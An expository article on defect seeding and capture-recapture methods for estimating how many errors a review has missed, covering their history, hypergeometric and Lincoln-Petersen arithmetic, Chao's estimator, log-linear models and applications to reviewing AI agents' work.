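# Defect seeding and capture-recapture estimates of undetected errors

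## The two estimates and where they came from

Defect seeding and capture-recapture are two statistical methods for estimating how many errors a review has missed. In defect seeding, someone hides known errors in the work before the review and then counts how many the reviewers caught. In capture-recapture, two or more reviewers search the same work separately, and the estimate comes from the overlap between their lists. Software engineers took up both methods in the 1970s, borrowing the arithmetic from biologists who used it to estimate fish and duck populations. The same arithmetic could in principle apply to the work of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write code or do other long tasks with little supervision.

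Suppose a team reviews code that an agent has written, finds 30 mistakes and fixes them. The count of 30 is little help in judging whether 3 or 300 remain, because a high count can come from a thorough review or from code so poor that any review would have found many. In *Software Quality*, an article on measurement for software testers, Pfleeger (1998) remarked that programmers are tempted to think each fault they find is the last. She also cited a contrary observation by the testing author Glenford Myers that the more faults testers have found, the more likely it is that others remain.

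Some organizations instead set limits on the number of defects an inspection finds. Briand and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, described a scheme with a lower limit that flags a poor inspection and an upper limit that flags a poor document. Setting such limits requires data from past projects, which may not exist, and inspectors may be tempted to find just enough defects to pass. As an alternative, they explored estimating the total number of defects and using the number remaining to decide whether to inspect again.

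### Terms

A defect is a mistake in a piece of work that a correct review should flag. Software engineers also call it a fault, a bug or an error. Natural defects arise during the work, while somebody inserts planted, or seeded, defects on purpose to measure the review. A review is any check that looks for defects, such as people reading the code, testers running it or one AI model checking what another wrote.

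The detection rate is the share of the defects present that a reviewer, or a whole review, finds. People who test AI systems call it recall. Residual defects are the ones the review misses. Reviewers also report defects that are not there, which are called false findings. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real.

Precision is much easier to measure than the detection rate, because the team can calculate it by checking its own reports. If the team's 30 defects came from 36 reports, 6 of them false, its precision was 30/36, or 83 percent. The detection rate is the number of defects found divided by the total, which is unknown. With 3 defects remaining, the rate would be 30/33, or 91 percent, and with 300 remaining it would be 30/330, or 9 percent. Seeding and capture-recapture are two ways to estimate that total.

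### Planting known defects

Before the review, somebody inserts 20 defects into the code and keeps a list of them. The reviewers, who have not seen the list, catch 15 of the 20 and also find 30 natural defects. Their detection rate on planted defects is 15/20, or 75 percent. If they catch natural defects at the same rate, then 30 is 75 percent of the natural defects that were there to begin with. That makes about 40, of which 10 remain. In one line:

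natural defects in all = planted × natural found / planted found = 20 × 30 / 15 = 40

Pfleeger writes this as N = Sn/s and credits it to Harlan Mills of IBM. Its weak point is the assumption that reviewers find planted and natural defects at the same rate. If the planted defects were easier to spot, and the reviewers caught only half of the natural ones, then 60 natural defects existed and 30 remain. False reports can also inflate the estimate, which would have been 48 instead of 40 if the team had counted its 6 false reports as natural defects.

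Planted defects that testers miss also have to be removed from the code, so whoever plants them must keep an exact list. Cameron's teaching notes, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (2013), include a problem in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. The estimated natural total is 300, so 81 natural faults remain along with 27 planted ones, for a total of 108.

### Comparing two reviewers

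Capture-recapture needs no planted defects. Reviewer A reads the code and finds 25 defects. Reviewer B reads the same code without seeing A's list and finds 20. Ten defects appear on both lists.

A's list contains half of what B found (10 of 20), which suggests a detection rate of about 50 percent for A. If A's 25 defects are half of the total, the total is 50. Starting from B leads to the same place: B found 10 of A's 25, or 40 percent, and 20 is 40 percent of 50. The general rule is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

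defects in all = found by A × found by B / found by both = 25 × 20 / 10 = 50

Between them the reviewers found 25 + 20 − 10 = 35 different defects, so about 15 remain.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 10 | 15 |
| **A missed it** | 10 | 15 (estimated) |

Three of the four cells are counts. The method estimates the fourth, the defects that both A and B missed, by assuming that A finds the same proportion of the defects B missed as of the defects B found.

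A large overlap suggests that few defects remain, because B's list tests how complete A's list is. If nearly everything B finds is already on A's list, then A has probably found nearly everything that a search like B's can find. If many of the defects B finds are not on A's list, each reviewer has found only a small part of the total, and there must be many more that neither has seen. The next table keeps the two lists at 25 and 20 defects and changes only the overlap.

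| Found by both | Different defects found | Total, simple formula | Remaining | Total, Chapman's form | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | no answer | no answer | 545 | 500 |
| 2 | 43 | 250 | 207 | 181 | 138 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| 10 | 35 | 50 | 15 | 48.6 | 13.6 |
| 15 | 30 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 33.1 | 3.1 |
| 18 | 27 | 27.8 | 0.8 | 27.7 | 0.7 |

The two reviewers who share only 2 defects have a longer combined list than the pair who share 18, 43 defects against 27, but their small overlap suggests that far more defects remain undetected. This inference assumes that the reviewers work independently and that no defect is much easier to find than another. Two people who both notice only the obvious mistakes will also produce a large overlap, even if they miss many others.

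The last two columns use a correction that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951. It adds one to each of the three counts and takes one away at the end:

(25 + 1) × (20 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 = 48.6

This happens because the overlap is in the denominator. When the overlap is small, losing a defect or two by chance raises the estimate more than gaining the same number lowers it. With no overlap, the simple formula gives no finite estimate. In *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, a monograph mainly for fisheries managers, Schwarz (2025) explains that the simple formula can be badly biased in small samples and that Chapman's version removes most of the bias. He cites Robson and Regier's rule of thumb that the remaining bias is negligible when the samples have more than 7 items in common.

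Rudner (1977), in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report for the US Air Force, shows the effect in a program with 6 errors, where one person finds 3 and another finds 2. Averaged over every way the two lists can overlap, the simple formula's estimate is 6.6 (with a stand-in value for the case of no overlap). Chapman's averages 5.8, which is slightly too low but closer to the true count.

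Neither version avoids a cruder problem, which Rudner called integer error. The overlap is a whole number, so the estimate changes in jumps. If reviewers A and B had found 9 defects in common instead of 10, the simple formula would estimate that about 20 remained undiscovered. With 11 in common, it would estimate between 11 and 12. One disagreement over whether two comments describe the same defect can shift the estimate that far.

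Rudner also showed that planting is a special case of comparing lists. The first list is the 20 planted defects, and the second is the 45 defects the reviewers found, of which 15 were planted and 30 natural. The overlap is 15, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 20 × 45 / 15 = 60 defects in the seeded program. Subtracting the 20 planted ones leaves the same 40 as before. In practice, to produce the first list, planting requires someone to invent realistic defects, whereas comparing lists requires a second search.

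### Origins

Comparing lists is by far the older of the two ideas. Schwarz traces similar methods back to Laplace, who estimated the population of France from birth registries in the eighteenth century. The estimate is usually named after Petersen, who studied fish in enclosed waters in the 1890s, and Lincoln, who in 1930 estimated the abundance of ducks from the return of bands. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them and waits for them to mix with the rest. The share of marked animals in a second catch then approximates the share of the population caught the first time. For defects, the "mark" is an entry on the first reviewer's list.

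Planting errors in programs has a different origin. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg, in his book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, proposed a practice he called "bebugging". A system would insert random errors into a program under test, record their locations and hide the record from the programmer. Weinberg took the idea from SAGE, the American air-defence network, whose operators watched radar screens for eight hours at a stretch, looking for aircraft that hardly ever came. Artificial signals kept them alert. Because the system had generated the signals, it could also measure each operator's performance.

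Weinberg was mostly interested in the programmer. He thought that people would look harder if they knew their program contained errors they had not put there. He also saw that the rate at which someone found the known errors could be used to estimate the rate for unknown ones, but he conceded that nobody could simulate a program bug as well as an aircraft on a radar screen.

Mills used the same technique to estimate how many errors remained. The usual reference is a 1972 IBM report, "On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs", though the idea may be a little older. *Publications of H.D. Mills*, a bibliography of his papers that the University of Tennessee put online in 2017, lists the report under July 1970, which would make it roughly contemporary with Weinberg's book.

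The two-person version reached software at about the same time, but sources differ on who proposed it. Rudner credited it to M. Hyman, who, like Mills, had suggested it in an internal memorandum. Six years later, Farr credited it to Rudner in a US Navy survey, *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (1983). Rudner worked out the statistics for both methods, starting from what Rudner called "the rash assumption that basically the process works".

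Cost limited the use of the two-person method. Farr pointed out that few organizations could afford two testing teams for one program, and that managers whose schedules slipped usually cut back on testing to make up the time. Inspections could avoid this cost because several people read the same design or code before anyone runs it, so a second list often exists already. In the early 1990s researchers began to apply capture-recapture to the lists of independent inspectors, and work at AT&T in 1992 was among the first cases.

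### Reviewers, residual defects and failures

A detection rate measures how well reviewers find defects, not how many defects remain in the work. If one agent's code contains 40 defects and another's contains 400, a team that catches 75 percent of them leaves 10 in the first program and 100 in the second. A mediocre team that catches only half leaves just 2 if the code had 4 to start with. An organization needs the detection rate to train or compare its reviewers, which was the use Weinberg had in mind, and the residual count to decide whether a particular piece of work is ready.

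Even a correct count of the remaining faults does not give the probability that a user will encounter a problem. In software engineering, a failure occurs when a program does not do what its requirements describe, and a fault is the mistake in the code that causes the failure. Farr defined a program's reliability as the probability that it runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A fault in a part of the program that nobody uses does not affect that probability.

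Errors can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. In *Zero-Defect Software*, Mills (1993) reworked data that Adams had published in 1980 on errors in nine major IBM products, including operating systems and compilers. About a third of the errors would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years on average, while roughly half a percent each caused one every 19 months. Mills calculated that the first group caused 0.8 percent of all failures and the second caused 34 percent.

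Mills, who had first proposed counting errors, concluded that it no longer made sense to treat them as "homogeneous objects to find and fix". By then he favoured tests that imitate the way people use a program. He calculated that fixing the next error found by such tests increases the time between failures about 30 times as much as fixing the next error found by tests designed to exercise every part of the code.

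On Adams's figures, a program with ten residual errors of the most obscure kind would fail about once in 500 years, while a program with just one of the most troublesome kind would fail every 19 months.

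## What statistical theory says about planted defects

Mills's formula comes from a standard problem in probability. An urn contains red balls, which stand for the planted defects, and white balls, which stand for the natural ones. A blindfolded person draws a handful without putting any back. If we know how many red balls went in, we can estimate the number of white ones from the mix in the handful. The blindfold represents the important assumption that every defect is equally easy to find.

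### The hypergeometric model

Suppose the work contains N natural defects and n planted ones, and the review finds r defects in all, k of them planted. If every defect is equally easy to find, the probability of this result follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k planted among r found) = C(n, k) × C(N, r − k) / C(N + n, r)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator is the number of ways to find k planted and r − k natural defects, and the denominator is the number of ways to find any r defects.

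In the earlier example the reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted defects and 30 natural ones, so n = 20, r = 45 and k = 15. If the code has 40 natural defects, the probability of exactly this result is 25 percent. It is 6 percent with 32 natural defects and 3 percent with 60.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of N that makes the observed result most probable. To find it, write M for the total N + n and compare each total with the one before. Raising the total from M − 1 to M multiplies the probability by

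(M − n)(M − r) / [M(M − n − r + k)]

This factor is greater than 1 as long as M is less than nr/k, so the probability rises until the total reaches nr/k and then falls. Subtracting the n planted defects gives n(r − k)/k, which is Mills's estimate and comes to 40 in the example. (When nr/k is a whole number there is a tie, and 39 natural defects would fit exactly as well as 40.)

### Confidence limits

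Many other values of N fit the result nearly as well. A 95 percent confidence interval includes every N for which the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a result at least as low are both at least 2.5 percent. In the example, the hypergeometric formula gives an interval of 31 to 63 natural defects. The reviewers found 30, so between 1 and 33 may remain, compared with the estimate of 10.

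Mills calculated a confidence level differently. The tester asserts that the program has at most k natural errors, plants n more and tests until all n planted errors are found. If more than k natural errors are found by then, the assertion is false. Otherwise, the tester accepts it with confidence n/(n + k + 1). If the program really had k + 1 natural errors, the tester would wrongly accept the assertion only if a natural error were the last of all the errors to turn up, which has probability (k + 1)/(n + k + 1). The confidence level is 1 minus this probability.

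This standard requires many planted errors, and the testers must find all of them. Accepting "no natural errors" with 95 percent confidence takes 19 planted errors, and accepting "at most four" takes 95. The formula also ignores how many natural errors the testers find before they find the last planted one. With 8 planted errors and an assertion of at most four natural errors, the confidence is 8/13, or 62 percent, whether the testers found four natural errors or none. Finding none is stronger evidence for the assertion, because if the program had five natural errors, the chance of finding all 8 planted errors before any of the five would be only 1 in 1,287.

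Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. They covered fixed sample sizes and sequential testing, in which the results determine when the test stops. The stopping rule does not affect the maximum likelihood estimate, but it can change the confidence limits. If the reviewers in the example had planned to stop at the 15th planted defect rather than the 45th defect of any kind, the same counts would give an interval of 32 to 63 instead of 31 to 63.

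### How many defects to plant

A quicker calculation uses only the planted defects. Catching 15 of 20 is compatible with a detection rate of about 53 to 89 percent (a 95 percent interval by Wilson's method). Dividing the 30 natural defects found by those two rates gives a total of roughly 34 to 56 natural defects. This range is narrower than the hypergeometric one because it ignores chance variation in how many natural defects were found.

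A review that catches every planted defect may still miss natural ones. If it catches all 20 planted defects, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its miss rate is no higher than about 14 percent, because a review with that miss rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 20. At that rate, a review that found 30 natural defects would have missed about 5. Clopper and Pearson published this kind of one-sided bound in 1934. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives such bounds and calls them exact because their probability of covering the true value never falls below the stated level.

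Planting more defects narrows the range, though slowly. The following figures come from the quick calculation, assuming that reviewers catch 75 percent of the planted defects and find 30 natural ones.

| Planted | Caught | Detection rate, 95% interval | Natural defects in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53–89% | 34–56 |
| 40 | 30 | 60–86% | 35–50 |
| 100 | 75 | 66–82% | 36–46 |
| 400 | 300 | 71–79% | 38–43 |

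Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many planted defects. A team is unlikely to plant 400 defects in code that has 40 of its own, and doing so might change how the reviewers search.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* includes a procedure for using a rough guess of the total number of errors to choose in advance how many to plant and how many to find. For a program with about 150 errors, including planted ones, and a tolerable standard error of 30, the number planted times the number found should be about 2,000. Planting 45 and finding 45 would meet this target. But only 105 of the 150 errors would then be natural, and a standard error of 30 is 29 percent of that number. Farr reported a stricter recommendation from Schick and Wolverton, that the average number of planted errors found should exceed 20 so that the estimate is close to unbiased.

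### When planted defects are easier to find

All of these intervals assume that reviewers find planted and natural defects at the same rate. Suppose instead that they catch a share p of the planted defects and a share q of the natural ones. On average they find np planted and Nq natural defects. Putting those into Mills's formula gives, apart from small-sample effects,

expected estimate = n × Nq / np = N × q/p

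The number planted cancels out, and the estimate equals the true total multiplied by q/p, which can be called the findability ratio. If natural defects are half as findable as planted ones, the estimate is half the true total. In the example, the 30 finds would then be 37.5 percent of the natural defects, so there would be 80 in all and 50 undetected instead of 10. If the planted defects are harder to find than natural ones, the ratio is above 1 and the estimate is too high.

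Planting more defects does not help, because it makes the estimate of p more precise but provides no information about q. All four ranges in the table above exclude 80, and the team that planted 400 defects would be as wrong as the others but more confident.

Yip (1995) derived an estimator that allows for testers finding real and planted errors at different rates, provided they know the ratio between the rates. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) then simulated the effect of using the wrong ratio. Their program had 400 real faults and 100 planted ones, and testing removed each fault as it appeared. In one set of 2,000 simulations, the real faults caused failures at half the rate of the planted ones, but the estimator treated the rates as equal. When testing stopped with half of the planted faults found, the average estimate was 238 real faults, and only 2 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained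 the true value of 400.

When testers had found 90 percent of the planted faults, the average estimate improved to 304, but none of the intervals contained 400. Both results follow from the formula above. By the time testers have found half of the planted faults, they have found about 29 percent of the real ones, and 400 × 29/50 is about 234. At 90 percent, they have found 68 percent of the real ones, which gives 304. Longer testing reduces the bias because both shares approach 100 percent, but the intervals narrow faster than the bias shrinks.

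Yip and colleagues tried to estimate the ratio between the failure rates of real and planted faults from the same test. With half of the planted faults found, about 44 percent of the simulations gave no answer. With 90 percent found and real faults failing at half the planted rate, most simulations gave an answer, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 97, compared with 30 when the ratio was known. The researchers advised getting the ratio from an outside source, or else making the planted faults as similar to real ones as possible.

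The second piece of advice is hard to check. Farr called the similarity assumption the biggest drawback of seeding and thought it impossible to verify, especially late in development. By then the easy errors, such as misspelled output, are gone and only very subtle ones remain. Planted defects that were realistic in the first round of review may be much too easy to find in the third.

If an outside source supplies a ratio, a team can correct its estimate by dividing by that ratio. If the team knows only that the ratio lies between 0.5 and 1, an estimate of 40 becomes a range of 40 to 80. Adding the sampling error from 20 planted defects widens the range to between 34 and about 112. Pinning down the ratio would improve the team's estimate more than planting another 80 defects.

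### Planting defects or finding the same ones again

Natural faults can also serve as known defects if a tester records each one when it first appears and counts how often later tests run into it again. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared this recapture design with a removal design, in which testers correct each fault and do not encounter it again. In their recapture design, testers also correct the fault but leave a counter in its place, so later tests can reach that point and be counted without harm. Either design can include planted faults.

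Their calculated standard errors for a program with 400 natural faults show how much each design depends on planting:

| Planted | Removal, 33% found | Recapture, 33% found | Removal, 70% found | Recapture, 70% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 248 | 66 | 39 | 19 |
| 40 | 89 | 56 | 30 | 18 |
| 200 | 49 | 42 | 21 | 16 |

Without planted faults, the removal design often gives no finite estimate early in testing. A third of the way through, this happened in 48 percent of simulated trials, and planting 40 faults cut the figure to 11 percent. Estimation is difficult because finding new faults slowly could mean either that few exist or that the tests are poor at finding them. Planted faults and repeat visits both help to distinguish between these explanations. Recapture gains much less from planting because it already has known faults.

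The table gives each design the same amount of testing, but planting and repeat visits both create extra detections to deal with. Lloyd and colleagues therefore also compared the designs at equal effort, counting every detection as one unit, whether the fault was planted, new or a repeat. By this measure, planting a few faults still helps a great deal when testing is light. Once testers have found about two thirds of the faults, planting gains nothing, and removal is the better design. They conceded that weighting all detections equally may not always be reasonable. The measure also leaves out the work of inventing believable faults, which would count further against planting.

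These comparisons cover only random error, because the model assumes that all faults, planted or real, are equally easy to find. When a third of the faults have been found, planting 40 reduces the standard error of the removal design from 248 to 89. But if real faults were only 0.8 times as easy to find as planted ones, the estimate would fall by 80, almost as much as the reduced standard error. Recapture avoids this risk because its known faults are real, although the faults that testers find first may well be the easy ones.

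### Planting by type

One possible repair, which statisticians call stratification, is to sort defects into types, plant some of each and make a separate estimate for each type. Suppose some code contains 20 simple defects and 40 subtle ones, and a review catches 90 percent of the simple ones and 30 percent of the subtle ones. The review finds 18 simple and 12 subtle defects, again 30 in all.

The review caught 18 of 20 planted simple defects and 3 of 10 planted subtle ones. It also found 18 real simple defects and 12 real subtle ones. The pooled formula estimates 30 × 30 / 21, or about 43 real defects, which is too low because simple defects made up a larger share of the planted set than of the real one. Separate estimates give 20 × 18 / 18 = 20 simple and 10 × 12 / 3 = 40 subtle defects, for a correct total of 60.

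Stratification corrects for planting the wrong mix of types, but not for differences in how easy planted and natural defects of the same type are to find. If the planted subtle defects were twice as likely to be found as the natural ones, the estimate for that type would still be half of what it should be. Stratification also divides a small sample into smaller ones. Catching 3 of 10 planted subtle defects is compatible with a detection rate of 11 to 60 percent, so the 12 natural subtle defects found could represent a total of 20 to 111.

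Rudner worked through a case in which a program had 2,000 errors, including the planted ones, of which 1,200 were easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. The tester found 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and no hard ones. Separate estimates could recover the numbers of easy and medium errors, but not the number of hard ones, because none had been found. The remedies were to keep testing until hard errors appeared, or to plant errors in the same proportions as the program's own. With 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard errors planted, the tester would expect to find 29 of the 100, and the pooled formula gives the correct total, 580 × 100 / 29 = 2,000, even though the tester found no hard errors.

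This requires knowing the proportions in advance. Records of earlier reviews, the obvious source, contain too many of the easy types because they include only the defects reviewers found. In the code with 20 simple and 40 subtle defects, simple defects made up 60 percent of those found but only a third of those present. A team that planted 60 percent simple defects to match its record would estimate a total of about 45 instead of 60.

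## What statistical theory says about overlapping finds

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate needs no planted defects, but it depends on five assumptions of its own:

- The work contains the same defects when each reviewer reads it.
- The team can tell when two reports describe the same defect.
- Every reported defect is real.
- The reviewers work independently, so A's finding a defect does not change the chance that B finds it.
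- A given reviewer is equally likely to find any of the defects.

The two reviewers do not have to be equally good. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues considered the first assumption, that the set of defects stays fixed, safe for inspections because all the inspectors usually read the same document (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, 2000). They thought the last assumption, that all defects are equally easy to find, needed the most attention because some are clearly easier to find than others. The first assumption would fail if an agent kept editing the code between two reviews.

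### When some defects are harder to find

Suppose reviewer A finds defect i with probability aᵢ and reviewer B finds it with probability bᵢ. Write ā and b̄ for the averages of these probabilities over all N defects. A's list then contains Nā defects on average, and B's contains Nb̄. The average overlap is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ, which equals N(āb̄ + c), where c is the covariance between the two probabilities. Multiplying the lists and dividing by the overlap gives, apart from small-sample effects,

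expected estimate = N × āb̄ / (āb̄ + c)

The covariance is positive when the same defects are easy for both A and B to find. The overlap is then larger than the formula allows for, so the estimate is too low.

Take 100 defects, of which each reviewer finds half with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. On average, the results are:

| | Present | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Found by neither |
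|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy defects | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard defects | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 41 |

The reviewers find 59 defects between them. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, so the team would conclude that 2 remain when 41 actually do. The large overlap makes each reviewer look 82 percent effective, but nearly all of the overlap consists of easy defects.

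Keeping the reviewers apart does not prevent this overlap, which occurred even though these two never communicated. The overlap increases further when reviewers talk to each other or have the same training.

Reviewers with complementary skills cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If the defects that were easy for B were hard for A, and vice versa, the two reviewers would find 91 of the 100 defects between them but only 9 in common. The estimated total would be 278, implying that 187 defects remained instead of the actual 9.

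The covariance is zero as long as one reviewer is equally likely to find every defect. A flawless check of a randomly chosen fifth of the code would come close to this, since it would find each defect with probability 0.2, whether the defect is easy or hard to find. On average, it would find 20 of the 100 defects, 10 of them already among the 50 on A's list, and 50 × 20 / 10 gives the correct total of 100.

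### Four standard models

Biologists met the same difficulty with animals, and inspection researchers adopted their models. In the models' names, t stands for time and means that all animals are harder to catch on some days, such as rainy ones, when small mammals stay at home. The letter h stands for heterogeneity and means that some animals are always harder to catch than others, such as old ones that move around less. In a review, the reviewers correspond to the days and the defects to the animals.

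| Model | Reviewers differ in skill | Defects differ in difficulty | Estimators that Briand and colleagues examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | no | no | maximum likelihood |
| Mt | yes | no | maximum likelihood, Chao |
| Mh | no | yes | jackknife, Chao |
| Mth | yes | yes | Chao |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate belongs to the model Mt. Mth, which looks the most realistic of the models, calculates the chance that a reviewer finds a defect by multiplying one number for the reviewer by another for the defect. Under this model, a better reviewer is therefore more likely to find every defect. Briand and colleagues pointed out that this does not describe inspectors who each look for a different type of defect.

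### Estimates from defects found once or twice

Models with unequal difficulty need to know how many reviewers found each defect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, gave a small example from software testing by online workers. They divided incoming reports into batches and treated each batch as one reviewer. Six batches contained 12 different bugs:

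| Number of batches reporting the bug | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bugs | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 7 bugs in the first column are singletons, and the 2 in the second are doubletons. Under M0, which assumes all bugs are equally easy to find, the maximum likelihood estimate is 14 bugs in total, leaving an estimated 2 undetected.

The jackknife starts by asking how many bugs the team would have lost with one batch fewer. Dropping a batch loses only the singletons in that batch, which is 7/6 of a bug on average. Five batches would therefore have found about 10.8 bugs, compared with 12 for six. If the number still missing shrinks in proportion to 1 over the number of batches, these two points lead to a total of

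12 + (5/6) × 7 = 17.8

This is the first-order jackknife. Higher orders allow the shortfall to shrink in more complicated ways and also use the counts of bugs found twice, three times and so on. The second order gives 21.4 here, and the third gives 24.0. *Robust Estimation of Population Size When Capture Probabilities Vary Among Animals* (Burnham and Overton, 1979) describes a procedure for choosing an order.

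Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, proposed a formula that needs only the singletons and doubletons:

total = found + singletons² / (2 × doubletons) = 12 + 49/4 = 24.25

Wang and colleagues calculated an Mth estimate of 24. Estimates from the same small table thus range from 2 to 12 remaining bugs, depending on the model.

### Why Chao's estimate is a lower bound

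Let pᵢ be the chance that any one of t reviewers finds defect i. The expected numbers of defects that nobody finds, that one reviewer finds and that two find are

unseen = Σ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ

singletons = Σ t pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻¹

doubletons = Σ [t(t − 1)/2] pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻²

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that (Σxᵢyᵢ)² can never exceed Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ². Choosing x² to be the terms of the first sum and y² to be pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻² makes each product xy equal to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻¹. Rearranging gives

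unseen ≥ [(t − 1)/t] × singletons² / (2 × doubletons)

Chao's original formula leaves out the factor (t − 1)/t, which is close to 1 when there are many samples. With six batches the factor is 5/6, and including it reduces the estimate from 24.25 to 22.2.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if all defects are equally easy to find. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, showed that the estimate is still nearly unbiased if the undetected defects are about as easy to find as those that only one reviewer found. The defects that many reviewers found can vary by any amount in how easy they are to find.

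The example with 50 easy and 50 hard defects illustrates this condition. Six such reviewers find about 73 of the 100 defects. Almost all the singletons and doubletons are then hard defects, and Chao's formula with the factor 5/6 gives a total of just under 100. M0 would give an estimate of less than one remaining defect. With only two reviewers, half of the singletons are easy defects that one person missed, and nearly all the doubletons are easy too. Chao's formula then gives 61, the same as Lincoln-Petersen.

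Adding another 100 defects that no reviewer can find would change none of the counts or estimates. Without a further assumption, these counts can therefore give at most a lower bound on the total number of defects.

Chao tested the formula on data from populations of known size. In one study, biologists put 135 rabbits in an enclosure and set traps on 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. Methods that assumed equal catchability gave estimates of 96 and 97. The jackknife gave 159, a refined version of it gave 142, and Chao's formula gave 134.

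A harder test used 420 taxis in Edinburgh, which an earlier researcher had sampled in various ways. In 14 sets of five samples each, the jackknife estimates averaged 285, and only one of their 95 percent intervals contained 420. Chao's estimates averaged 399, and 13 of the 14 intervals computed by Chao's recommended method contained 420. But Chao's individual estimates ranged from 253 to 691. The highest came from a set with 78 singletons and only 5 doubletons, where a few more repeat sightings would have changed the result greatly. The bound holds only on average, so a single estimate can be well above the true number.

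Chao advised using at least five samples, but few reviews have that many readers. Briand and colleagues found that estimates from real inspections with few inspectors could be seriously low.

### Three or more lists

All four models treat reviewers as independent once the model has allowed for skill and difficulty. Log-linear models drop this requirement by including terms for dependence between particular reviewers. With three reviewers, each defect has a pattern such as 101, meaning that the first and third found it and the second did not. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three digits. The model for the expected number of defects with each pattern is

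log(expected number) = u + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃ + u₁₂x₁x₂ + u₁₃x₁x₃ + u₂₃x₂x₃ + u₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

The terms with one subscript describe how much each reviewer finds, and those with two describe how strongly each pair's findings are associated. The last term describes how the association between the first two reviewers' findings depends on whether the third found the defect.

This model has eight parameters, but the team can observe only seven patterns, because 000 never appears on any list. For K lists, as *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains, there are 2ᴷ parameters and 2ᴷ − 1 observed patterns. The usual remedy is to set the last term to zero. The number of unseen defects then follows from the other counts:

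n₀₀₀ = n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

With two lists, the same step sets u₁₂ to zero, which treats the reviewers as independent and gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. With three lists, it means that the association between the first two reviewers' findings is as strong among the defects the third reviewer missed as among those the third found. Statisticians measure this association with an odds ratio, which equals 1 if the two reviewers are independent and is greater than 1 if they tend to find the same defects.

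A third reviewer, C, provides some evidence about dependence between A and B. Among the defects C found, the team can count how many both A and B found, how many only A found, how many only B found and how many neither found. These four counts complete the two-by-two table and give the odds ratio. Among the defects C missed, the team can't count those that A and B also missed, which is the number it is trying to estimate. More data from the same three reviewers would not supply that count.

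*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that capture-recapture models in general rely on an assumption about the items missing from every list, which the observed counts cannot test. The counts can reveal that a model fits the observed patterns badly, but two models that fit them equally well can give totally different estimates. With four or more lists, the usual assumption also becomes hard to judge because it concerns ratios of odds ratios.

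Their example uses four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, with 4,400 different names between them. Setting the highest-order term to zero gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths. They considered it more plausible that two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent. Those lists had 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 on both, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 9,691 deaths.

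The paper then varies the assumption of independence. If the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 30% lower for people missing from the other list than for people on it, the estimate would rise to 12,942. The paper advises against publishing any estimate unless someone can justify an assumption from knowledge of how the lists were compiled.

A review team can do the same calculation. In the earlier example with lists of 25 and 20 defects and an overlap of 10, the estimated number of defects that both reviewers missed is 15 times the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 would double that estimate to 30. But it is difficult to guess a suitable range for the odds ratio. In the example with 100 defects, differences in difficulty alone produce an odds ratio of about 21.

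### What the direction of dependence can establish

Assuming that reviewers do not tend to avoid each other's finds is weaker than assuming independence. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) applies this weaker assumption to AI agents that screen items for a human expert. If the agents' finds are independent or positively dependent, the Lincoln-Petersen calculation gives a lower limit on the number of items missed. The finds meet this condition, for example, when the agents search separately and an item that is easier for one agent is never harder for another.

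In one hypothetical case, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of them. Each reviewer alone found 30 of the 120, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found 12. Among the papers the third reviewer missed, the first two each found 30 alone and 6 together. All three reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 good papers, which means they found at most 120 of 270, or 44 percent.

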